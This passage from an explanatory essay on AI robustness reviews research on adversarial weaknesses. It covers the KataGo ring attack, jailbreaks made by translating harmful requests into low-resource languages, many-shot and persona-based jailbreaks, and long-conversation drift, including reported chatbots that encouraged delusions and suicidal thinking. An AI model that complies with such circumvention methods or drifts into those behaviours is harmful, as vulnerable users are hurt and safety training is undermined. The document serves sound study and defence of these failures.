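KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and amateurs used it for practice and analysis, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the ring before. Such rings can occur in normal play but are very uncommon. Wu suggests that the network passes information round the ring without any sign that it has come back to where it started, so it counts the same empty points several times and rates the group as very safe. KataGo would have had a nearly perfect record against ordinary opponents, even though its weakness covers a whole family of positions and doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves.

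One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then used the method without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on the public server, a version of KataGo that someone else had set up. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone. Other players have since reproduced the method against several other top programs. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the strategy as simple enough for an amateur to copy, though the expert's games don't test that claim.

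### Defences that held until the next search

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with rings. Within months, the original attacker won almost no games. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

Commenting on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a forum post about the attack, one reader asked whether KataGo had one or two bugs that more training could remove, or so many errors that every repair would leave another to find. Much of the available evidence comes from *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), which tested three defences by training new attackers against each. The first defence was the training on ring positions that KataGo's developers had continued to expand. The second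 alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, training KataGo against each new attacker and then training another attacker against the improved KataGo. The third replaced the convolutional network, which builds up its reading of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

| Defended program | Attack | Program's search (visits per move) | Attacker's win rate |
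|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. The 65% in the first row falls to 27% if KataGo searches 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research institute behind the work. The separately trained attacker in the fifth row won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, but it used less than 5% of the computation spent on the defended program. Even the last attacker in the series used only 26%.

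Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation. Each defended program in the nine rounds soon beat the attacker it had trained against, and usually all the earlier ones. The next attacker then changed the size or location of the ring, or the stones inside it. People barely notice these changes and can defend against the new attack just as easily. The program had learned from its training examples to handle particular rings, but had not learned the general idea, which any beginner can learn.

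Most of the attacks Tseng and colleagues found used rings, which suggests one large family of errors more than an endless variety. The gift attack is an exception, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from recapturing. The number of other families is unknown because a search can miss failures. Since the vision transformer shared the ring weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect the training method. A program that only plays copies of itself may never meet an opponent who builds rings.

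They also report a concurrent study by other researchers in which a network combining the two designs was more robust to ring positions but still vulnerable. Later papers such as *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) use the original ring attacker to test how well new networks use information from the whole board. The newest KataGo version that Tseng and colleagues attacked is from May 2024, so their win rates may not hold for the current version.

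### Failures that a person can state

Adversarial search found both the altered photographs and the ring attack, but only the ring attack exposed a weakness that people can easily describe. Ilyas and colleagues describe the patterns behind adversarial images as incomprehensible to humans. Someone who has one such image can test it again on the same classifier or on others, but can't tell by looking at it which other photographs will fail. KataGo overrates the safety of a group of stones that forms a closed ring, and a player who knows this can create the failure in a position that no search has reached.

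Describing the weakness in a sentence also makes it testable. Wang and colleagues took positions with a ring and changed one or two stones to break the ring while keeping the score and the best next moves nearly the same. In several versions of KataGo, the network's evaluation changed dramatically. This is good evidence that the ring itself triggers the error. We can therefore include the trigger when we describe the disposition, as a tendency to misjudge rings, and estimate its strength by sampling many different rings.

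A human's understanding of an attack may carry over to other models better than the attacking program does. Without retraining, the attacking program won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong Go programs. The human expert beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, a setting at which it normally plays far better than humans. He was also a much better Go player than the attacking program, which may account for part of the difference.

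The two kinds of failure aren't sharply distinct. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* describes an experiment in which people saw adversarial images and guessed which label a computer would give them. They did well above chance on most of the images, so some of the patterns that mislead classifiers may be partly visible to people.

A failure that people can describe in words is also more likely to turn up in ordinary use. A precisely computed change to an image's 150,000 pixel values will practically never occur by accident, and a person can't produce it by hand. Rings of stones were rare in Go because players had no reason to build them until 2022, when they became useful for beating Go programs.

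## Rare languages: the same weakness met by accident and by design

People write in rare languages every day, whereas almost nobody built a ring of stones on a Go board by accident. About 1.2 billion people speak languages with little digital text, and any of them may ask a chat assistant something in the language they use at home. Someone who doesn't know the language can produce much the same question with a translation service, hoping that the model will answer what it would refuse in English. A test in a rare language therefore measures how a model handles both a natural shift and a simple attack.

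Researchers rank languages by how much training text exists. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses each language's share of Common Crawl, a collection of web pages that is the main source of pretraining text for most language models. The paper calls a language high-resource if its share is above 1%, medium-resource if it is between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource if it is below 0.1%. By this measure Bengali is low-resource, although about 285 million people speak it as a first language.

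### Translated requests in 2023

Deng and colleagues used Google Translate to translate 15 harmful English requests from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 into 30 languages, ten at each resource level, and sent them to the version of ChatGPT then in use. The share of unsafe answers rose from about 11% in high-resource languages to about 55% in low-resource ones. The set of requests was small, and they were written to get past safety training.

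For the main test, native speakers translated 315 requests into nine languages, and the researchers tested GPT-4 as well as ChatGPT. The paper distinguishes two scenarios. In the unintentional one, a person asks in their own language and happens to get past the safety training. The researchers simulated this by sending the translated request alone. In the intentional one, a person tries to get past the safety training on purpose, which they simulated by combining the translated request with a popular English jailbreak.

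| Language of the request | ChatGPT, request alone | GPT-4, request alone | ChatGPT, with jailbreak | GPT-4, with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6% | 1.0% | 72.1% | 28.3% |
| High-resource (Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese) | 4.3% | 3.6% | 81.9% | 40.2% |
| Medium-resource (Arabic, Korean, Thai) | 11.3% | 4.1% | 81.5% | 37.1% |
| Low-resource (Bengali, Swahili, Javanese) | 14.9% | 10.2% | 79.4% | 44.8% |

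Without the jailbreak, unsafe answers were about three times as common in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. With it, the resource level made little difference, and the jailbreak accounted for most of the rise in unsafe answers. Translating the jailbreak made it weaker. ChatGPT's average rate of unsafe answers over the nine languages fell from 80.9% to 58.7%, with the largest drop in low-resource languages. Deng and colleagues suspect that the model no longer fully understood the jailbreak once it was translated.

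The rates behind the averages vary widely by language. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 28.3% of the requests in Bengali but to 7.9% in Swahili, the same rate as in Vietnamese.

The word "unintentional" can mislead here, because nearly all the requests came from a collection of attempts to make a model misbehave. The 14.9% is the chance of an unsafe answer to a harmful request of that sort, and an ordinary Bengali speaker's chance of getting one is certainly much lower. Still, some people ask such questions innocently. In one of the paper's examples, a question about hiding self-harm, which someone in distress might ask, got a safe answer in English and Chinese but an unsafe one in Thai and Swahili.

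In the notation used earlier, the test estimates $p(x)$, which doesn't depend on who sends the request. The speaker and the attacker differ only in how often they send it. Suppose a service receives 50 requests a day in a rare language, all of which it ought to refuse, and answers 15% of them, or seven or eight a day. Another 1,000 people a day send such requests in English, and the service answers 1% of those, or ten a day. If all those people start translating their requests into the rare language, the ten unsafe answers become 150, with no change in the model and no new speakers of the language.

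An attacker can also try several languages. When Deng and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any language produced an unsafe answer, ChatGPT's rate on the plain requests rose from an average of 10.2% per language to 44.8%, and GPT-4's from 6.0% to 27.3%. Trying the same nine languages for every request is a very small adversarial search. If failures in the nine languages had been independent, ChatGPT's rate would have been about 63%, so some requests must have tended to fail in several languages.

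At about the same time, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, used machine translation to put 520 harmful requests to GPT-4 in other languages. Under 1% of the requests succeeded in English, compared with 43% in Scots Gaelic and 53% in Zulu. An attacker who could choose among four low-resource languages succeeded on 79%, compared with 56% for the popular English jailbreak. But about two thirds of the answers in Hmong and Guarani were "unclear", meaning they were nonsense or neither helped nor refused.

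### Understanding and willingness

For a model to give a harmful answer, three things have to happen, and we can write their chances as a product:

$$\Pr[\text{harm}] = \Pr[\text{understands}] \times \Pr[\text{complies} \mid \text{understands}] \times \Pr[\text{can answer} \mid \text{complies}]$$

Safety training is meant to lower the middle factor. In a rare language the other two may also be low, and then the model will give few harmful answers whatever the middle factor is. For example, Deng and colleagues tested Vicuna, an open model not tuned for safety. It gave unsafe answers to 57% of the English requests and only 23% of the Bengali ones. It was no more careful in Bengali, where 75% of its answers were incoherent or irrelevant and only 2% were safe.

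Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, therefore sorted GPT-4's answers into harmful, harmless (mostly refusals) and irrelevant. Their harmful rate leaves irrelevant answers out:

$$\text{harmful rate} = \frac{\text{harmful}}{\text{harmful} + \text{harmless}}$$

A separate following rate gives the share of all answers that were relevant. In nine high-resource languages the harmful rate was 0% to 2% and the following rate 98% to 100%. In the low-resource languages they were 25% to 38% and 65% to 82%. This is how two of those languages compare if we convert the published rates into shares of all answers:

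| | Armenian | Kamba |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant answers | 18% | 35% |
| Harmless answers | 61% | 47% |
| Harmful answers | 21% | 18% |
| Harmful rate among relevant answers | 26% | 28% |
| All answers that were not harmless | 39% | 53% |

GPT-4 looks slightly safer in Kamba if testers count only harmful answers, but far less safe if they count everything except refusals. Among the requests it seems to have understood, it behaved about the same in both languages. This last comparison is the relevant one for judging the model's willingness to comply, while someone estimating the damage done by a release would want the share of harmful answers.

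An answer on the right subject may still be useless to the person who asked. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce the Scots Gaelic result and found that GPT-4's full answers were "generally vacuous or incoherent". They propose a score that is zero for a refusal and otherwise averages how specific and how convincing the answer is, so gibberish also scores zero. The 43% is probably too high, but some of those successes may be real, since Yong and colleagues report coherent, harmful answers in many cases. Souly and colleagues also found that jailbreaks which get past safety training tend to make a model less capable, which the third factor in the product accounts for.

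The same problem appears within a single language. People paste odd characters, slang and encoded data into chat windows, and attackers use them to disguise harmful requests. Maddula (2026), in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, altered 300 harmful English requests in six ways and gave them to five small models. When the requests were in plain text, 22.9% of the answers were harmful, and the models almost always understood the request. When the requests were encoded as strings of letters and digits, only 0.13% of the answers were harmful, but the models misunderstood 65.6% of the requests.

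Each altered request had a plain original, so Maddula could trace what happened to the failures. The plain requests drew 343 harmful answers. When encoded, the same requests drew 299 misunderstandings, 34 safe answers, 10 unclassifiable answers and no harmful ones. Mistral 7B complied with 91% of the plain requests, but answered an encoded request for help attacking a database with a recipe for tomato sauce. A test that recorded only whether answers were harmful would make encoding look like an excellent safety measure.

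Some of those misunderstandings may be an artefact of the scoring, because the automated judge classed answers as misunderstandings more readily than a human checker did. The study also included no harmless encoded requests to test how well the models could read the encoding. A larger model that reads it easily might either refuse or comply.

### What newer models do

In May 2026, Marx and Dunaiski reported in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* that translating a harmful request is no longer enough to get a harmful answer. They tested seven commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on Deng and colleagues' requests in Afrikaans, Kiswahili (Swahili), isiXhosa and isiZulu (Zulu). Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, with 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili. Yong and colleagues found a rate of 53% for Zulu in 2023,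 which suggests that models have improved, although the two studies used different requests and models.

The improvement for Kiswahili is doubtful. Marx and Dunaiski contrast their result with a 2023 rate of 83.49%, but that figure is for requests with the English jailbreak attached. Without it, the translated requests drew unsafe answers 7.9% of the time. The new test was also small, because only 47 requests passed a check on translation quality. English had the lowest rate for every model. The differences between languages were not statistically significant (p = 0.089), but a test this small could easily have missed a moderate gap.

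Attacks that spread the request over several messages still worked, drawing harmful answers in 53% to 84% of the English attempts, depending on the model. With machine translation, the average success rate was lower in isiXhosa and isiZulu, and more replies were nonsensical. To see whether poor translation was the reason, the researchers had native speakers correct the first message and then carry on the conversation themselves.

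| Language | Machine-translated script | Human speakers |
|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% |
| Kiswahili | 62.3% | 63.3% |
| isiXhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% |
| isiZulu | 49.1% | 61.7% |

The paper's conclusion puts the gains at 28.6% for isiXhosa and 30.6% for isiZulu, but its results show rises of 12.3 and 12.7 percentage points, or about 27% and 26% in relative terms. Marx and Dunaiski take the gains as confirmation that bad translation had made the models look safer than they were. That probably explains part of the gains, but success in English rose by 15 percentage points with no translation. The human speakers could adapt to each reply, unlike a fixed script, and their skill varied widely, with individual success rates in isiZulu ranging from 29% to 79%.

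A test on more recent models is less reassuring about plain requests. Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, wrote 60 requests about crimes familiar in Nigeria, such as local fraud schemes and meter tampering, and had native speakers draft the Hausa versions. They phrased each request in four ways, varying the tense. GPT-5.1's overall share of safe answers fell from 45.4% in English to 30.8% in Hausa, and its share for direct requests in the present tense fell from 61.7% to 30.0%. The overall share rose slightly for Gemini 3 Pro, from 25.4% to 27.9%, and rose for Claude Opus 4.5 from 37.1% to 44.6%. Said and Sani suggest that Claude refuses more when it is unsure of a request.

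All three models have since had successors, and each figure for one tense in one language rests on only 60 answers scored by an automated judge. But a fall of half on direct requests strongly suggests that language alone still matters. The test also shows that a rare language can have opposite effects on different models.

Government institutes and offices from Singapore, Kenya, Japan, the UK and elsewhere have also tested for the gap, in a joint exercise covering ten languages and two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). An answer had to be both safe and relevant to count as acceptable. Results in other languages stayed within about 10% to 15% of those in English, and even Mandarin and Japanese lagged. Gibberish was more common in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. In several languages the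 models gave a warning and then some of the harmful instructions anyway. Most results come from a single run.

The choice of model may matter more than the choice of language. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), the two models in the institutes' exercise differed by up to 31 points in Kiswahili. Small open models still show a gap between English and other languages. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B gave no unsafe answers to 75 English requests but 35 (9.3%) to the 375 translations into five languages. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety training can degrade in lower-resource and mixed languages.

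Differences in how well models understand a language also confound these results. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), which covers six models in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, attributes much of the apparent safety in poorly understood languages to a failure to engage with the request. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) compares how well models understood requests in each language with how often they then produced harm. Better understanding was correlated with more harm among six open models (0.42) and with less harm among closed commercial models (−0.39), though the second correlation could be chance (p = 0.083). If the difference is real, it would fit the idea that commercial developers have extended safety training to more of the languages their models know.

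### Why ability spreads further than refusal

Yong and colleagues class the language gap as "mismatched generalization", the first of the two causes of failure described at the start. Wei and colleagues use this name for cases where a model's refusals don't extend to everything it can do. The model learns some Zulu in pretraining, but its safety training is mostly in English.

If this account is right, a model should show no gap before safety training, and Shen and colleagues found almost none. The untuned version of Llama 2 had a harmful rate of 77.4% in high-resource languages and 80.4% in low-resource ones. After the developer's own safety training, the rates were 35.6% and 57.0%. The training lowered the rate in both groups, but by nearly twice as many percentage points in the high-resource languages, which the model already knew well.

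If this account is right, safety training in a language should also help in that language. SeaLLM, which was trained on Southeast Asian languages, gave unsafe answers to 4.4% of Deng and colleagues' requests in Thai, compared with 18.1% for ChatGPT. In Swahili, which its training did not cover, SeaLLM's rate was 30.5%. Deng and colleagues also trained ChatGPT on 500 example exchanges in ten languages, and its average rate of unsafe answers to the plain requests fell from 10.2% to 4.0%. Larger proportions of safety examples made it less accurate on general questions.

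In Shen and colleagues' experiments, however, translated safety examples did little for Llama 2 in low-resource languages. Part of the training used a second model to score answers, and in those languages it could tell a good answer from a harmful one only about half the time, no better than guessing. Shen and colleagues trace the problem to pretraining, since safety training has little knowledge to build on in a language the model barely knows. The riskiest languages may be those in the middle, which a model knows well enough to give useful harmful answers but not well enough for its refusals to carry over. Among Yong and colleagues' four low-resource languages, Zulu and Scots Gaelic had the highest attack success rates and far fewer unclear answers than Hmong and Guarani.

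Models' activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes an input, suggest that models have some of what they would need to refuse harmful requests in rare languages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) tested three models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. A pattern in the activations that separated harmful from harmless requests in high-resource languages also separated them in low-resource ones. But harmful requests scored lower on this pattern in low-resource languages, so fewer of them reached the range in which the models refuse. Resetting the threshold improved the balance of refusals without retraining.

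### Whether a gap in coverage is a disposition

On the proportion view, GPT-4 in 2023 was disposed to comply with harmful requests in Zulu, since it did so about half the time. The trigger is also easy to state, and it covers every sentence in a language instead of one odd string. A developer might object that the model merely lacked Zulu refusals and had no disposition to help with harm, but many dispositions come from something missing. A glass is fragile partly because nobody toughened it, and the accounts of dispositions described earlier define fragility by what the glass would do, not by how it came to be that way.

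How far that disposition extends beyond Zulu depends on how much weight each language gets. In Yong and colleagues' test, GPT-4's rate of complying with harmful requests is about 1% if nearly all the weight goes to English, and about 14% if all thirteen languages, including English, count equally. Vetter's emphasis on variety favours the 14% figure, but a figure closer to 1% is better for forecasting harm in use until attackers learn to translate their requests.

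Failing to understand a harmful request doesn't show that a model would refuse it. Mistral 7B's tomato sauce recipe is not evidence of whether it would help with the attack, and its 91% compliance in plain text suggests that it would. A lack of harmful answers in a rare language is evidence of a disposition to refuse only if the tester has shown that the model can answer harmless questions in that language.

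A harmful answer to a plain translated request is stronger evidence of a disposition, because the request contains no persuasion. The request resembles the bare offer in *Jacobson*, where the majority thought that prompt acceptance shows a disposition already present. The activation results suggest a simple explanation: the model refuses when an internal signal of harm is strong enough, and the signal weakens in languages it knows less well. So a harmful answer in Zulu needn't mean that the model has a separate Zulu-speaking self that wants to help criminals. If this explanation is right, the signal should also be weak in untested languages that the model knows poorly, and a developer could check this by measuring it there before anyone searches for an attack.

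## Long conversations: drift with and without an attacker

Each time a chat model replies, its input $x$ is the whole conversation so far. After several hours, that input is far longer than the short exchanges that make up most safety training. As with rare languages, both ordinary users and attackers produce such inputs. Someone may keep talking because they are lonely or have a large program to write, while an attacker may continue after a refusal in the hope that the model will eventually comply.

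### Distress in long ChatGPT conversations

After cases in which people had turned to ChatGPT during acute crises, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges. As a conversation grows, it wrote, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT directs someone to a hotline when they first mention suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it gives an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. The person in the example isn't trying to get past the safeguards. OpenAI did not say how often this happened.

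Here "degrade" means that $p(x)$ is higher for some long inputs than for short ones. The weights stay fixed, so the training does not wear off.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also reported that its latest models were over 95% reliable on a new set of long conversations. OpenAI based these conversations on real situations and selected the ones most likely to go wrong, so the failure rate of roughly 5% doesn't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use.

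OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported that safe responses in long test conversations had improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. The tests count how often the model gives the response OpenAI intended in conversations that imitate high-risk situations. The danger in these conversations becomes clear only gradually, so the tests partly measure whether the model understands that an ordinary-looking request is connected to worrying signs from earlier. In the August 2025 example, by contrast, the person had stated their intent and the model had already responded well once.

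OpenAI gave no starting rates. If the 50% is a relative gain, the earlier rate was at most 67%, since 1.5 times anything higher would exceed 100%. The rate could have risen from 60% to 90%, or from 20% to 30%. If the 50% means percentage points, the earlier rate was at most 50%. The figures also don't show how often such conversations go wrong in real use, or how the model would have answered the same request earlier in the conversation.

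Outside researchers have studied logs from users who were harmed. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), every participant had talked to a chatbot that professed romantic or strong platonic affection and misrepresented its sentience or abilities. Conversations with such behaviour were about twice as long as those without it. The behaviour may have kept people talking, but a longer conversation also gives it more chances to appear. *DelusionEval* (2026) built a test from the transcripts of 18 people who reported delusional spirals. It found in August 2026 that current chatbots still behaved in ways typical of those spirals. Both studies used selected cases, so they show that the behaviour occurs and persists but not how common it is. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) tested nine widely used chatbots with simulated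 patients and found that risk typically built up over several turns.

### The assistant as a direction

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for changes inside models as conversations go wrong. A model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, and the researchers wanted to locate the helpful assistant among them. They needed access to activations, so they used three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

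They listed 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and wrote five instructions for playing each. Each model answered 240 questions under every instruction, which gave 1,200 answers per role. A second model judged how fully each answer was in character, and the researchers discarded those that weren't. For each role, they averaged the activations in a middle layer over all the words of the remaining answers. The result is a role vector, a list of numbers that represents the model playing that role. They did the same for the model's ordinary behaviour, with either no instruction or a neutral one, such as to respond as itself.

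The Assistant Axis is the difference between the average for ordinary behaviour and the average of the role vectors:

$$v = \bar{a} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i$$

Here $\bar{a}$ is the average activation when the model acts as its normal self, and $r_1, \dots, r_N$ are the vectors for roles it played fully. To measure how assistant-like the model is at a given point, we project its current activations $h$ onto the direction $v$, giving $\langle h, v\rangle$. A high value means the model is close to its usual character.

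Any two averages differ in some direction, so the researchers checked whether the Assistant Axis was meaningful. They looked for the direction along which the role vectors vary most, using a method that had no information about which character was the assistant. In all three models, that direction ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as evaluator and consultant. It closely matched the Assistant Axis, and the default assistant sat almost at one end of it. When the researchers pushed the activations of two pretrained models with no later training along the axis, the models more often described themselves as helpful professionals such as therapists and consultants. The direction therefore seems to come largely from pretraining.

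Lu and colleagues expect a single linear direction to miss part of what makes up the assistant. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar direction but uses it only as a measuring scale, and does not claim it is the one true axis.

### Which conversations cause drift

Lu and colleagues then had other models play users in four kinds of conversation, with 100 conversations of each kind and up to 15 turns per conversation. Coding and writing help kept the models near the assistant end throughout. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI caused persona drift, a steady move away from the trained assistant character during a conversation. All three models drifted, regardless of which of three models played the user.

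To find which messages led to drift, the researchers compared 15,000 user messages with the model's position on the axis in the reply that followed. Requests for checklists, edits or technical explanations kept the model in character. It drifted after emotional disclosures, demands that it describe its own experience, and complaints that its caution was only a performance. The content of the latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the position moved from the previous reply.

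So the model's position depends mostly on the user's latest message and less on its previous position. On this evidence, length matters mainly because a long conversation can turn to messages that push the model out of its normal range. Later messages can also bring it back. In one test, a jailbreak assigned Qwen a criminal role, and Qwen complied with unethical requests. After a series of ordinary how-to questions, its position returned to the normal range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the runs.

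### From drift to harmful answers

A model that has left its usual character isn't necessarily dangerous. Lu and colleagues tested this with two-turn conversations, in which the first turn assigned a role and asked an unrelated question, and the second asked a harmful question. They paired each of 2,750 first turns with 440 harmful questions. The further the model was from the assistant end after the first turn, the more often it gave harmful answers. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation in the rate of harmful answers. Near the assistant end, harmful answers were very rare. Far from it, the rate depended on the role. An angel and a demon were about equally far away, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

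These first turns resemble mild jailbreaks more than conversations with an unhappy person. The evidence of harm from drift without an attack is a handful of case studies with simulated users. In one, Qwen at first answered carefully about whether it was conscious, but ended by assuring a user with worried relatives that the user was not losing touch with reality. In others, Qwen and Llama encouraged a distressed user to withdraw from other people and missed signs of a crisis, and Llama later encouraged suicidal thinking. In each case the model's position on the axis fell as its replies got worse.

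The researchers then tried to prevent the drift with activation capping, which stops a model's position from falling below a chosen value $\tau$:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

If $v$ has length 1 and $\tau = 10$, a position of 12 doesn't change, because the minimum is 0. A position of 4 gives a minimum of −6, so the formula adds $6v$ and raises the position to 10. Lu and colleagues applied the formula at eight layers in Qwen and sixteen in Llama, and set $\tau$ close to the assistant's typical position.

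The researchers tested capping on 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks, which tell a model to become someone who would comply. Without capping, these attacks succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. The same questions asked plainly led to harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. A summary by Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, gives the reduction as roughly 50%. At those rates, between a quarter and nearly half of the attacks would still succeed. The researchers chose the layers and the cap by comparing results on these same jailbreak and ability tests, so the reduction could be smaller on new jailbreaks.

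Lu and colleagues tested capping on drift without an attacker by replaying the case studies with the same user messages. With capping, Qwen hedged about consciousness and no longer encouraged the user's delusions, and both models suggested that distressed users also talk to other people. Lu and colleagues give no failure rates for these conversations, with or without capping. A replay also can't show how a real user would have reacted to the better answers.

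### Coding sessions and models talking to each other

The finding that coding keeps a model in character may not hold for long sessions. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, collected 57 real coding-agent sessions, most of them software work and some longer than a thousand turns. They copied a session at various points, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was, and then discarded the copy. For comparison, they asked the same question after an equal length of meaningless text. On a 0-to-3 scale of how assistant-like the answer was, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after one real session than after the meaningless text.

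After a real session, a model that normally says it has no preferences might choose Python. This change isn't harmful, and the study measured the manner of the answers, not the models' activations, so it doesn't directly contradict Lu and colleagues. But it does show that ordinary work caused a change, and in newer models than theirs. The change often appeared by the earliest point measured and didn't steadily grow. Other real sessions, and the same session with its parts shuffled, had a similar effect. One short reminder restored the usual manner in nearly all the models tested, though control messages suggested that the interruption itself caused much of the recovery.

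Some drift levels off. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, tracked how far three open models moved from the user's stated goal by comparing their word probabilities with those of GPT-4.1. If $D$ is that distance at one turn, they fitted the change by the next turn as

$$\Delta D = a + bD$$

When $b$ is negative, the distance $D$ tends to shrink when it is large, and it settles near $-a/b$. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated resting level was 20.4, and reminders of the goal lowered it to 17.6. The conversations lasted only about ten turns and the study measured adherence to a task, so refusals could behave differently.

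Models can also drift without a human user. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate controversial topics with each other for 20 turns. When a model debated a copy of itself, its replies moved towards an "attractor", a region of style and content typical of that model, whatever the topic. When two different models debated, each tended to move towards the other's attractor, but to different degrees. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

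The study's score for how separate these regions are is weaker evidence than it looks. It takes the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of the nearest other model, then divides it by the spread of the first model's own final replies. That distance includes the spread of both models, so the score always exceeds 1, and two models with identical sets of replies would score 2. Four of the eight models listed scored below 2. Better evidence is that repeated runs returned to similar regions and that the models still separated in a version with neutral roles.

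Ko and Geiping also cite a 2025 Anthropic report on what it called a "spiritual bliss" state. In more than 90% of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4, the models moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and ended in near-wordless symbols. Lu and colleagues saw something similar when they pushed Llama and Gemma far from the assistant end of the axis, which made them write in a mystical, theatrical style. The two behaviors may be related, but Ko and Geiping measured text, not activations, so it isn't clear that their models moved along the same kind of axis.

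Conversations between copies of a model are useful evidence about its dispositions because the model writes almost all the input. The state they settle into depends mainly on the model, unlike a failure rate in ordinary use. But they are weak evidence of how often the model drifts with people, who bring their own topics and moods.

### Attacks that use length

In 2024, Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, studied an attack that fills a long input with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions. On Claude 2.0, the attack failed with five examples and worked consistently with 256. The researchers found that its success followed a power law in the number of examples $n$:

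$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{harmful answer})] = C n^{-\alpha} + K$$

The left side falls as the harmful answer becomes more likely. $C$ sets the starting difficulty, $\alpha$ sets how quickly examples help, and $K$ is a floor that more examples can't get below. Further safety training made harmful answers less likely at the start but didn't reduce $\alpha$. When $K$ is 0, reaching a given level $L$ takes $n = (C/L)^{1/\alpha}$ examples. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, training that doubled $C$ would force the attacker to use four times as many examples, but the attack would still work.

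Harmless tasks followed power laws too. Through in-context learning, for instance, models answer trivia better when the input contains more worked examples. Anil and colleagues suggest that the attack relies on this same ability, which developers want to keep. If so, an ordinary conversation could have a weaker version of the same effect, because the model's own earlier replies, including each small concession, would act as examples of how the assistant answers, as the attack's invented exchanges do.

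Those models are old. Salmani and Lewis (September 2026) tried a simpler approach on newer open models in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*. They had a second copy of each model play a user who kept pursuing one harmful request, about either specialised medical advice or weapons. They did not optimise the attack, and they kept measuring after the first unsafe reply. A separate model judged each reply.

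| Model | Request | Safe at first reply | Safe at 6th reply | Safe at 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

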